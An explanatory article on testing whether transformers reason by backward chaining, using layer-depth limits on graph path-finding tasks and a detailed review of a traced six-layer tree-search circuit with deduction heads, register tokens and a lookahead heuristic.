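# Layer-Depth Limits as a Test for Backward Chaining in Transformers

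## Transformer layers, backward chaining and the path-finding task

Backward chaining is reasoning that starts from the goal. To decide whether a conclusion holds, a reasoner looks for a rule that would yield it, takes that rule's condition as the new goal, and repeats until it meets a known fact. Programmers wrote this method into theorem provers and expert systems. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, instead learn whatever procedure they follow during training, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour or from the numbers inside the network.

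A transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each step of a chain uses a layer, a long enough chain will need more layers than the model has, so the length at which the model starts to fail may be evidence of how it reasons. The strength of that evidence depends on how information moves through a transformer and on the task researchers use to look for backward chaining, which is finding a path through a small graph.

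### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in path-finding experiments, the names of graph nodes. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position carries its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have contributed. In the notation of Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, slightly adapted, layer ℓ updates the vector x at position i like this:

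xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. After the last of the L layers, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. A forward pass is one run through all L layers and yields one next-token prediction.

The MLP processes each position separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can read from, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the position's own stream. The weights depend on the vectors at these positions, so the information already at a position can determine where the head reads from next. A layer can have many heads working in parallel. Most language models also have a causal mask, which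 prevents each position from reading later ones, so information flows only from left to right.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is guess the next token from the present one. One layer allows one move, and a second layer can act on what the first has brought in. Suppose the last position needs a fact stored at position 5, but the pointer to position 5 is at position 8. A head in layer 1 can fetch the pointer, but no other head in layer 1 can use it, because they all read the residual stream as it was before the layer began. The fact therefore cannot arrive before layer 2. In general, a transformer with L layers can make at most L moves in one forward pass when each move depends on the one before.

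This limits how many steps can happen one after another. The total amount of work can still be enormous, since every position and every head computes at once. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this distinction precise by measuring the longest chain of elementary operations between points that a human could read, such as output tokens. For a standard transformer, their upper bound on that chain is proportional to L times a term that grows only logarithmically with input length and vector width. For Google's 1B model, the smallest Gemma 3 model they analysed, the bound is 4,490 operations at the maximum input length. A layer can therefore involve many arithmetical steps in sequence, and L counts only the rounds in which information can move between positions. Much of the later argument depends on the further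 assumption that each round carries out exactly one step of reasoning.

The depth limit applies only within a single forward pass. After each pass, the model appends its new token to the input and runs again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that in a transformer, these tokens are the only way results from later layers can get back to earlier ones. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore spread a long chain over many passes, so a test of depth has to ask for the answer straight away.

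The limit also applies beyond toy models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) finds that its version of the measure correlates strongly with layer count across models with public weights, and that it has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also cites OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some designs escape the limit by feeding internal vectors back into the network without first reducing them to ordinary tokens, so L no longer caps the number of successive steps.

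### Rules, chains and graphs

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, give a small example of reasoning by rules. In a different order, the rules are:

- If Alice is a mammal, she has fur.
- If she has fur, she sheds.
- If she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded.
- If she is a bird, she is warm-blooded.
- If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver.

Alice is a mammal, and the task is to prove that she can shiver.

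Forward chaining starts from the known fact and applies every rule whose condition holds. The first round gives "has fur" and "warm-blooded", and the second gives "sheds" and "can shiver". This completes the proof, but "has fur" and "sheds" are not needed for it. Backward chaining starts from "can shiver". One rule yields that conclusion, and its condition, "warm-blooded", becomes the new goal. Two rules yield "warm-blooded". One requires Alice to be a bird, which nothing supports, and the other requires her to be a mammal, which is given. Both procedures find the same proof, so a correct answer does not show which one a reasoner used.

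The rules form a graph in which each statement is a node and each rule is an arrow, or directed edge, from its condition to its conclusion. The proof is then a path from "mammal" to "can shiver". Forward chaining follows the arrows, and backward chaining follows them in reverse. The translation is one-to-one, but it works only for rules with a single condition, since a rule that needs two facts at once can't be drawn as one arrow. Using sentences instead of node numbers seems to make little difference to training. When Saparov and colleagues retrained their small transformers on such sentences, the models learned in much the same way and again had more trouble as the graphs grew.

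"Warm-blooded" has two arrows coming in. Without the rule about birds, the graph would be a tree, with "mammal" as the root and exactly one parent for every other node. Searching backward in a tree requires no choices, because the chain of parents leads to the root. Searching forward requires a choice wherever a node has several children. In a binary tree, where a node has at most two children, five steps forward can reach 32 candidates, while five steps backward reach only one.

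### Finding a path from a shuffled edge list

In the path-finding task, the prompt lists a graph's edges (pairs of node names), followed by the goal and the starting node. The model must output the path from start to goal, one node at a time. Brinkmann and colleagues use binary trees for the six-layer model whose circuit they trace. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so each problem has one right answer. Saparov and colleagues use directed graphs without cycles, in which a node may have several parents. Their models output only the next node, and any node on a route to the goal counts as correct.

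An example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, is small enough to solve by hand. The start is node 4, the goal is node 7, and the edges, in one of their many possible orders, are:

5→10, 2→7, 4→9, 1→3, 8→2, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6

Working backward, one scans the list for the edge that ends in 7 and finds 2→7. The edge that ends in 2 is 8→2, and the edge that ends in 8 is 4→8, which reaches the start. The path is 4, 8, 2, 7. Working forward from 4, one has to track three candidates, first 8, 5 and 9, then 2, 10 and 1, and reaches 7 only at the third step.

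The first choice is the hard part. Three edges leave node 4, and none is marked as leading to 7. Before a model can output 8, it has to trace the whole connection between 7 and 8 without having written down any of the nodes in between. After that it only has to copy, because only one edge leaves 8 and only one leaves 2. A model can therefore have high average accuracy over all the nodes of the path and still fail completely at the only choice that requires search.

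The order of the edges matters too. If the list kept each branch's edges together, the grouping would reveal part of the answer, so the edges are shuffled to leave the model only the links themselves to work from. Frydenlund tested both arrangements on graphs with two branches of five nodes each (counting the start), training 11 models per condition. All 11 models learned the task when he shuffled only the order of the branches, but none did when he shuffled the individual edges.

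There is also direct evidence that a single step backward is easy to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models to output the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. Even models trained from scratch then solved a task on which they had otherwise only guessed. Frydenlund repeated the experiment, and every run succeeded. In reverse order, however, each output requires only one step from a node already in the context, whereas in forward order the model must work out the entire chain within the first forward pass. These results therefore show that transformers learn the single step, but not that they learn to stack several steps in successive layers.

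### The star graph

Frydenlund's example is a star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced as the "path-star". Several arms of equal length extend from a central node, and the model must pick the arm that ends at the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the graph as a tree in which only the root branches. If there are D arms and each has M nodes, including the central node, the graph has D(M−1)+1 nodes. For example, a graph with three arms of four nodes has ten nodes.

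The equal arms remove local clues. In an irregular tree, a child of the current node may have no children of its own, and a model can reject it by checking its edges. More generally, a model can prefer nodes that appear to lead further. This doesn't help in a star graph with arms of reasonable length, because every node between the centre and the tips has one edge in and one edge out, and all the arms end at the same distance. Without the name of the goal, the chance of picking the right neighbour of the centre is exactly 1/D. To do reliably better, a model must connect the goal to the first node of the goal's arm.

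Even here, the answer does not show which direction the network searched. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe two ways to solve the puzzle. One examines every arm from the centre outwards and keeps the one that ends at the goal. The other starts at the goal and follows the single path back. They regard the backward solution as the straightforward one, but a trained network may not have found it.

### Path length and lookahead

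Path length is the number of edges between the current node and the goal. It shrinks as the model writes. In the example, it is 3 when the model chooses node 8, then 2, then 1. Path length is the natural measure of difficulty for a backward chainer, which has to cover that distance.

A model can sometimes do with less. Take a graph with start S and goal G, in which the right path runs S→A→B→C→G and a wrong branch runs S→X→Y and stops. The path length at S is 4. But a search that goes forward along both branches finds after two steps that the wrong one ends at Y without meeting the goal. Since G is reachable, A must be the right choice, and the search never had to get anywhere near G. Saparov and colleagues call the number of steps that a model must search in this sense the lookahead, and define it as

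lookahead = min{|P|, max |Sᵢ|}

where |P| is the length of the path to the goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths from the start that share no further node with it. The maximum appears because the search must exhaust every wrong branch, and the longest one takes the most steps. The minimum appears because the search can also stop as soon as it meets the goal. In the small graph the lookahead is min{4, 2} = 2. Extend the wrong branch to four edges and it becomes 4; extend it to ten and it stays at 4.

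The difference matters for any test that plots accuracy against path length. If the right path in the small graph grows to twenty edges and the wrong branch stays the same, a backward chainer must cover twenty edges, while a model that eliminates dead ends still needs only two steps. Graphs with short wrong branches are common, at least among those generated at random. When Saparov and colleagues sampled ten million random graphs with 41 nodes each, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and values above 6 were extremely rare. A model could do well on many long paths in data like these without searching far in either direction. In a star graph, path length and lookahead are equal at the centre because every wrong arm is as long as the right one, so a star graph gives a cleaner measure of how far a model can search than a random tree does.

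On a star graph, a transformer with L layers that chains backward one edge per layer should choose the first node correctly if the goal is at most about L−1 edges away, since the first layer is used to assemble the edges. On longer arms, it should do no better than chance unless it has another method.

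## Why one step per layer gives a maximum path length

The figure of L−1 edges follows from what a single backward step needs. To climb from a node to its parent, an attention head at the last position has to find the edge that ends in that node and copy in the node at its other end. Brinkmann and colleagues call a head that does this a deduction head. It works only if the last position already holds the node to climb from and some other position holds both ends of the right edge. Neither condition is met when the prompt enters the network, because the last position has only the name of the current node, the goal is at an earlier position, and the two nodes of each edge occupy separate positions.

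At the second node of every edge, the first layer copies in the first node, so that this position holds the whole edge. At the last position, it copies in the goal. In the six-layer model that Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed, one head does both, because where it reads depends on position. Inside the edge list it reads the previous token, and after the list it reads the fixed position of the goal. The two copies don't depend on each other, so they fit into one layer. Climbing uses both results, so it can't start before layer 2.

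Layer 1 writes the goal into the last position. Each later layer finds the edge that ends in the node the previous layer wrote, then writes that node's parent, which is one edge further from the goal. Layer ℓ therefore writes the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal. A model with L layers that works this way can climb at most L−1 edges in one forward pass, and this limit is the depth bound.

In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) get the same count by setting a transformer's weights directly instead of training it. The first layer joins neighbouring tokens and each later layer takes one step, so an eight-layer model completes seven steps. Their chains run forward from a given start, so the bound does not depend on the direction of the search. The prompt format does affect it, because if each edge were a single token and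 the prompt ended with the goal, no layer would be needed to join tokens and the same circuit could climb L edges.

### Six layers, one at a time

For example, a six-layer model might need to find the path A→B→C→D→E→F, where A is the current node and F is the goal. Other branches may leave A, but the search never follows them.

| Layer | Node written at the last position | Edges above the goal |
|---|---|---|
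| 1 | F (and both ends of each edge come together elsewhere) | 0 |
| 2 | E | 1 |
| 3 | D | 2 |
| 4 | C | 3 |
| 5 | B | 4 |
| 6 | A | 5 |

The search reaches A in the last layer, but the model has to output node B, which layer 5 has already written.

If a node Z is added in front of A and becomes the current node, the goal is six edges away. Layer 6 again writes A, which is the right answer even though the search never reaches Z. A six-layer model can handle this path if its search only has to reach the current node's child, which gives a limit of L edges. If the search has to reach the current node itself, the limit is L−1. Brinkmann and colleagues state L−1 in their paper, though they have also informally described the limit as a distance of up to L.

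The count that applies depends on how the model picks its answer from the trail. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so after layer 6 the last position can hold traces of all six nodes from F up to A. If every goal in the data is six edges away, the answer is always the node that layer 6 wrote, and the model can learn to read out only that node. If the distances vary, the model needs some sign of which node on the trail comes directly after the current one, and it gets this sign when the trail reaches the current node. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on paths of many lengths, and it seems to follow the stricter count, since it starts to rely heavily on results stored at other positions once the goal is more than five edges away.

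Star graphs with arms of a single length are the case where the looser count could apply. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) train each model on one such length and leave out arms of two edges, because there the model can return the goal's neighbour. By the same reasoning, an arm of m edges takes m−1 backward steps, although they count m. In a shallow model, a difference of one edge can change whether a failure matches the prediction, so an experimenter should choose the count before looking at the results.

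### Steps that take several layers

Nothing guarantees that a single layer is enough for a step, and in large pretrained models it may well not be. Call the consecutive layers that together carry out one step a layer group, and let g be their number. Let s be the number of layers that the model spends on set-up, including any it needs at the end to read out the answer. That leaves L−s layers for climbing, and the longest path the model can handle is

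reach = ⌊(L − s) / g⌋

where the brackets mean the whole part of the number. With s = 1 and g = 1 this is L−1. If the search only has to arrive at the child, the reach is one edge longer.

For example, a model with 32 layers that uses two for set-up and four for each step has a reach of ⌊30/4⌋ = 7 edges, with two layers left over. Adding one layer would not change the reach, but adding two would complete another group of four and raise it to 8.

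The formula also makes the prediction harder to falsify, because anyone who chooses s and g after seeing the results can match almost any failure. For example, a limit of seven edges at 32 layers fits both s = 2 with g = 4 and s = 10 with g = 3, since ⌊30/4⌋ and ⌊22/3⌋ are both 7. At 64 layers, the first setting gives a reach of 15 and the second gives 18. The experimenter therefore has to either measure s and g inside the network first, or train models of several depths and check that the reach grows by about 1/g for each added layer. The second approach assumes that deeper models learn the same circuit with the same s and g, which they may not.

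### The predicted accuracy curve

On a star graph with k arms, a model with this circuit should find the right arm practically every time, as long as the goal is within reach. Beyond that, it has a trail that it cannot connect to the current node, and it can only guess:

accuracy = 1 if the path length is at most the reach, and 1/k if it is longer

With six layers, four arms and the stricter count, accuracy should be close to 100% for arms of up to five edges and 25% for longer arms.

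Because the guessing level varies with the number of arms, Xu and colleagues rescale accuracy to a score they call skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, and a model that guesses at random has a skill of 0. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms but 0.67 with ten. Under the depth bound, skill should drop from 1 to 0 at the same path length regardless of the number of arms.

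A gradual decline would suggest a different cause. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability q, and that the model guesses if any step fails. Its skill at path length d is then q^d. With q = 0.95, skill falls to 0.77 at five edges and 0.60 at ten, without a sudden drop. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, a few solved examples in the prompt and had it answer without written reasoning. Its skill was almost perfect on arms of four edges, between 0.70 and 0.92 on arms of five, and between 0.36 and 0.76 on arms of six, depending on the number of arms. This looks more like accumulating errors than a model running out of layers at one length.

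Accuracy may also drop to a level other than 1/k, which assumes that the model falls back on guessing among the neighbours. A model that output the last node it had reached would usually name a node further down the correct arm, and its accuracy would fall towards zero. Xu and colleagues found errors of this kind when they tested fine-tuned models on longer arms than those in training. Several models scored below chance, and 95% of the errors of one of them, Qwen 2.5-7B, were nodes on the correct arm. Wrong answers can therefore be evidence of a search even when accuracy is low. But these errors don't show that the number of layers limited the search, because Qwen 2.5-7B had trained only on arms of three edges and could also have made them by always taking three steps.

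The path through a tree may contain several forks, and the model must guess at each one that backward chaining doesn't reach. Brinkmann and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every node of the path matches, so the model's predicted accuracy is the product of 1/kᵢ over the forks where it guesses, where kᵢ is the number of branches at fork i.

For example, a six-layer model with a reach of five might face a path of nine edges. Nodes at distances of 9, 7, 6 and 3 edges from the goal have two children each, and the other nodes on the path have one. The fork at distance 3 is within reach, so the model gets it right. It has to guess at the other three, so it finds the whole path in ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of cases. If the experimenter instead scores the nine moves separately, giving the model the correct path so far each time, six moves are certain and three are coin flips, so the expected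 score is 7.5 out of 9, or 83%. If the reach is counted as six instead of five, only two guesses remain and whole-path accuracy doubles to 25%.

### What the prediction assumes

This limit holds only if each layer group completes exactly one step. A model could cover two edges at once if it had memorised where they lead together, which is possible when the facts are in the weights. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained models on facts such as who is whose instructor, then tested them on questions that combined two, three or four of these facts. The test questions were held out of training, so memorised answers could not help. In a successful four-step model, the intermediate names appeared in order from the shallower layers to the deeper ones. In path-finding, random node names also make memorisation unhelpful, because no two nodes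 keep the same relation from one prompt to the next.

The limit also requires that the model build only one chain, at the last position. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that a question with k hops usually needs at least k layers. But if other positions have already joined several steps of the path, the last position can add all of those steps at once. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum for a sufficiently wide model with L attention layers between 2^(L−1)−1 and (3^(L−1)−1)/2 steps. For six layers that is 31 to 121 steps, compared with five for a single chain.

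Other work also casts doubt on a strict limit of one step per layer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which transformers learned to perform more successive operations than they had layers. Yao and colleagues, however, argue from a theoretical lower bound that depth may have to grow with the number of steps. But the facts in their task are in the weights, while Tian and colleagues put them in the prompt, where many positions can each work on part of the chain. Path-finding tasks also put the facts in the prompt, and the model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied merges separately stored stretches of the path when the goal is too far away for a single chain.

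Intermediate output would remove the limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that gets from the goal to the root of a tree by outputting each parent in turn. Wang and colleagues show that two layers suffice for any number of steps if the model writes out each result. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward path before answering, the models solved arms of twenty edges after only 20 training updates. For a commercial model, the experimenter also has to switch off any hidden reasoning, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-5.4.

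A useful heuristic would raise accuracy on paths longer than the bound. Suppose a simple rule settles half of the forks that the search cannot reach, for instance because one of the two branches visibly ends. Expected accuracy at such a fork then rises from 50% to 75%, and in the nine-edge example the whole-path score rises from 12.5% to about 42%. Brinkmann and colleagues found a rule of this kind in their model, where it favours child nodes that have children of their own. The star graph largely prevents such rules from helping.

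Finally, training must have produced the complete circuit. The depth bound is the most the circuit could do using every layer, and a trained model may fall far short of it. Yao and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers, more than enough for four steps at one layer each. On the larger of their two datasets, accuracy on four-step questions was 2% with the basic amount of training data and 100% with a hundred times as many questions. A training failure can also produce the guessing-level accuracy that the depth limit predicts. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) reports that models trained to write out star-graph paths soon learn to copy any neighbour of the current node. At the centre this gives an accuracy of 1/k, and the correct solution becomes very hard to learn afterwards.

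### From a collapse to a mechanism

Someone who observes the predicted drop might reason as follows:

1. If the model chains backward one edge per layer, its accuracy collapses beyond L−1 edges.
2. Its accuracy collapses beyond L−1 edges.
3. Therefore, the model chains backward one edge per layer.

This affirms the consequent. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may be false, because something else may cause the same collapse. For example, the forward chains of Wang and colleagues could cause it, since they have the same limit of L−1 steps.

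The results of Xu and colleagues show that a collapse in accuracy can be misleading even when there are independent signs of backward chaining. They trained small transformers with eight layers. The models succeeded on arms of three edges, and when there were three or more arms, their attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the centre, moving backward from layer to layer. On arms of four edges, the models only guessed. A shortage of layers does not explain this failure, because eight layers should reach seven edges at one edge per layer, and models with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four edges. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to training, during which the models did not learn the longer procedure.

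For a collapse to count as evidence, the rival explanations have to predict something else. How much it counts follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the model chains backward) / P(result if the rival is true)

Forward chaining at one edge per layer predicts the same collapse as backward chaining with the same probability, so observing the collapse doesn't change the odds between them. Incomplete training also predicts a failure, but not at any particular length, so the strength of the evidence against it depends on how precise the result is. If incomplete training were equally likely to cause failure at any of ten lengths, a collapse at exactly the predicted length would favour the depth bound by ten to one. A general finding that accuracy falls on long paths would hardly favour the depth bound at all. Collapses at the predicted lengths in models of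 different depths would multiply the odds in its favour, provided that training failures in these models are independent, but they wouldn't show whether the models search forward or backward.

If accuracy does not collapse at L−1 edges, that does not rule out backward chaining either, because one of the assumptions above could be false instead. Brinkmann and colleagues' model chains backward but still solves longer paths, because it also merges stored stretches of path and uses a heuristic. An experimenter who sees no drop has to check for such additional mechanisms before ruling out backward chaining.

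## The tree-search model in which the circuit was traced

Brinkmann and colleagues published their analysis in August 2024. Their transformer has six layers, so a single backward chain can climb at most five edges, yet the model finds the right path in almost every tree. They looked inside the network to learn what it does when the goal is more than five edges away.

### The model and its training

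Each example is a random binary tree with 16 nodes and 15 edges. The path always runs from the root to a randomly chosen leaf (a node without children). Each node has two tokens, one used when it starts an edge and one used when it ends an edge. Three punctuation marks bring the vocabulary to 35 tokens.

The transformer has 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees in less than a day on a single graphics card. Having one head per layer makes the circuit easier to trace, because each position can gather information in only one pattern per layer. It also means that a layer with several functions must use the same head for all of them, as happens in the last two layers.

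The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It cannot have memorised the answers, because more than 10¹⁷ different trees of this size exist.

### How many paths exceed the bound

This score conflicts with a simple depth limit only if many of the test paths were longer than five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole test set, not by path length. Some of their plots have path length on one axis, but these show the effects of interventions on the network, not accuracy.

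Part of the breakdown by path length can be reconstructed because the trees were drawn uniformly at random. Across all labelled binary trees with 16 nodes, about 47% of the leaves are more than five edges below the root, and about 33% are more than six. At the 47% rate, roughly 7,000 of the test paths were too long for a single chain. The model made only about 45 errors, so even if all of them fell on these paths, it got more than 99% of them right. Accuracy therefore did not collapse at five edges, or at six on the looser count.

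Only about one leaf in 700 is 13 or more edges from the root, which comes to about 20 trees in the test set. The model could have failed on all of them and still scored 99.7%.

### Deduction heads

One of the example trees in the paper has two long branches:

12→10→0→8→1→5→11→7→4→13→15

12→14→6→9→2→3

The root is node 12 and the goal is node 15, ten edges away. The only fork is at the root, where the model has to choose between nodes 10 and 14. After that it can follow the single edge that leaves each node, so a model that could not search far enough would get this tree right half the time.

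Layer 1 prepares for the search by joining the two nodes of every edge and copying the goal into the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from the vector at one position. They measured each probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. When a probe was used to identify an edge from the position of its second node, the score rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the first node the score reached only 0.19, because the causal mask hides the second node from that position. For the goal, the score at the positions where the model writes the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

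From layer 2 on, deduction heads move up the tree. They resemble induction heads, which other researchers had already found in language models. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. A deduction head instead goes from B back to A.

In the example, the last position holds 15 after layer 1. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 15, which is 13→15, and copies in 13. The head in layer 3 uses that result to find 4→13 and copies in 4. Layers 4, 5 and 6 add nodes 7, 11 and 5. Layer 6 is the last layer, so the chain stops at node 5, four edges below node 10, and does not yet connect the goal to either child of the root.

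Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in the first two layers from the weights, by multiplying the matrices that determine which tokens a head matches. In layer 2, the copied goal matches the token for the same node at the end of an edge. This analysis becomes intractable in later layers, where the heads also pass information to one another through the MLPs, so the evidence for those layers comes from attention patterns and interventions.

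The later heads do not move up the tree in every case. When the root is only four edges from the goal, layer 5 completes the chain, and the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head.

Brinkmann and colleagues found further evidence by replacing the last few layers with a linear map trained to predict the next node from the residual stream at that depth. This gives the best simple guess available after each layer. They drew these guesses on four example trees, with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges, to show the climb. The examples illustrate the procedure, but four are too few to show how regularly the model follows it.

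### Swapping activations between trees

To test the chain on many trees, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a method other researchers introduced in 2022. It turns a claim about what a component does into a prediction about which of its outputs can be swapped. If the head in layer ℓ writes only the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal, its output should be the same in any two trees with the same node in that position, even if the trees otherwise differ.

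In the example tree, the head in layer 3 should write node 4, which is two edges above node 15. In a second tree, the goal is node 8 and the path to it ends 4→2→8, so the node two edges above the goal is again 4. The experimenter runs the model on both trees and inserts the head's output from the second tree into the run on the first. If the head passes on only node 4, the prediction should stay the same. If it also passes on something about the goal or the rest of the branch, that information will be false for the first tree, and the prediction should get worse.

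The measure is the share of the model's performance that survives the swap:

share recovered = (loss after the swap − loss of uniform guessing) / (loss of the intact model − loss of uniform guessing)

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A share of 100% means that the swap did no harm, and 0% means that the loss is the same as if the model gave all 35 tokens equal probability. The share can also be negative. If the intact model's loss is close to zero, −100% corresponds to a typical probability of 1/35², or about 1 in 1,200, for the correct token. A probability that low requires the model to give much more probability to wrong tokens than to the correct one.

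For paths of up to five edges, the swaps left close to 100% of the performance intact. On longer paths, this remained largely true of the heads in the first four layers. But when Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6, the model gave wrong answers with high confidence. On long paths, these two heads must therefore pass on more than the node that a deduction head would write. This change occurs at the path length that the depth bound predicts, although the model's overall accuracy does not reveal it.

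A head would also show near-full recovery if the rest of the network did not use its output, because swapping that output would change nothing. When the root is four edges away, for instance, the head in layer 6 is not climbing, so a harmless swap there cannot confirm that it climbs. The test also swaps the output of only one head at a time, and other parts of the network may compensate for the swap. Near-full recovery is therefore convincing mainly in combination with the attention patterns, in which the heads read from the edges that a backward chain would use.

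### Register tokens and path merging

In the example tree, the chain from node 15 gets only as far as node 5. The model can cover the remaining distance because it builds other chains in parallel at positions whose original content it does not need. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Some are punctuation marks, and others hold the first node of an edge, which becomes redundant once layer 1 has copied it to the second node's position.

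In the paper's examples, most register tokens lie between positions 36 and 44, near the end of the edge list, which fills positions 0 to 44. These positions can therefore read most of the edges despite the causal mask. The goal comes after the list, at position 45, so a register token inside the list cannot use the goal when it starts to climb.

The starting node depends largely on the token's position. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues found in 1,000 trees that position 36 starts from node 6 most of the time, but from another node if 6 has not yet appeared in the list or is a leaf. They traced this pattern to the weights of layer 1, which match particular positions with particular node names. Since the names are random, node 6 can be almost anywhere in the tree. The model therefore starts climbing from several effectively random nodes before the goal appears in its input, and most of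 this work may be useless.

The last position can then merge a stored chain with its own if the two share a node. After four layers in the example, it holds nodes 15, 13, 4 and 7. Suppose that one register token started at node 7 and now holds 7, 11, 5 and 1, while another started at node 1 and holds 1, 8, 0 and 10. In layer 5, the last position copies in the rest of the chain from node 7, because both chains contain that node, and reaches node 1. In layer 6, it does the same with the chain from node 1 and reaches node 10, the correct next node, having covered nine edges in six layers.

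This is a favourable case. Chains that start on the other branch would not help, and even chains on the right branch may leave a gap. Several register tokens make it more likely that at least one is useful. The model merges chains only in its last layers, whereas a network that merged them at every node and in every layer could reach exponentially further.

To check whether the register tokens store these chains, Brinkmann and colleagues first used the attention patterns to work out which chain each token should contain. They could do this because each head attends almost entirely to a single position. They then trained a probe on 8,000 examples to recover the expected chain from the register token's vector after layer 4. The probe's F1 score was 92.82 out of 100 on a test set of the same size. The vectors therefore contain the information, but a probe can also recover information that the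 network never uses.

So they replaced the contents of the register tokens after layer 4 with contents from another tree and let the last two layers run as usual. They did this only at nodes with several children, where more than one next step is possible. They then measured the change in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In ten runs of 1,000 samples each, the replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a clear effect at greater distances.

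These distances fit the stricter count of L−1. When the goal is four edges away, layer 5 already completes the chain. At five edges, the chain is not complete until the last layer, which may be why the stored chains begin to matter slightly at that distance.

This result is better evidence on the central question than a drop in accuracy would be. Incomplete training could make a model fail at six edges, but it would not explain why a successful model starts to depend on stored chains at exactly that distance. However, Brinkmann and colleagues report the effect only in logits, so it is unclear how many right answers the replacement turned into wrong ones.

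Register tokens also suggest that the number of layers alone does not determine a model's reach. A longer prompt offers more positions for storing chains, even if the extra tokens carry no information. Brinkmann and colleagues cite related work in which adding uninformative tokens to the end of a prompt improved language models' performance. Adding or removing punctuation in a depth test might therefore change the point at which a model fails, even if the number of layers stays the same.

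### Preferring children that have children

Even on long paths, the predictions depend on both the stored chains and a heuristic that Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead. In the last two layers, this heuristic favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Probes at the last position show when the necessary information arrives. For identifying the children of the current node, the F1 score is 0 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. For identifying whether those children are leaves, the scores are 0, 49.71 and 95.76.

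The heads in layers 5 and 6 find suitable children indirectly. They read every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they read lowers the logit of the node at its end and raises the logit of the node at its start. For nodes that are not yet on the path, this has the following effects:

| Node | Edge leading to it | Edges leaving it | Resulting logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with children | skipped | raise it | higher |
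| Child of the current node, leaf | skipped | none | about the same |
| Other node with children | lowers it | raise it | about the same |
| Other leaf | lowers it | none | lower |

Nodes already on the path also lower their own logits, which keeps the model from going back to them.

Long paths are harder for backward chaining, but they are easier for the heuristic because they leave fewer nodes for side branches. A path of d edges uses d+1 of the tree's 16 nodes and leaves 15−d for side branches, so a path of ten edges can have at most five forks and a path of 13 edges at most two. The side branches are also small, and if a branch is a single leaf, the heuristic picks the right child.

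The heuristic does not help in the example tree, because both children of the root have children themselves. It can even favour the wrong node at the last step of a path, because the goal is always a leaf and its sibling may have children. At that distance from the goal, the backward chain is complete and has to outweigh the heuristic.

Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the causal scrubbing test, but left in place everything that the heads in the last two layers read from register tokens and from the second nodes of edges. The model now kept most of its performance at all path lengths. They concluded that backward chaining, merging and the heuristic together account for most of the model's behaviour.

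That conclusion may well be right, but the exemption is large. Deduction heads also read from the second nodes of edges, so the test has little left to swap in layers 5 and 6. The result indicates which positions supply the extra information on long paths, but it cannot confirm that the heads use that information exactly as the paper describes.

### Why the score hides the limit

The chain that starts at the goal climbs one edge per layer through the first four layers, whatever the path length. Someone who saw only the model's answers might conclude that each layer climbs several edges at once, because the limit becomes visible only when an experimenter intervenes on the network.

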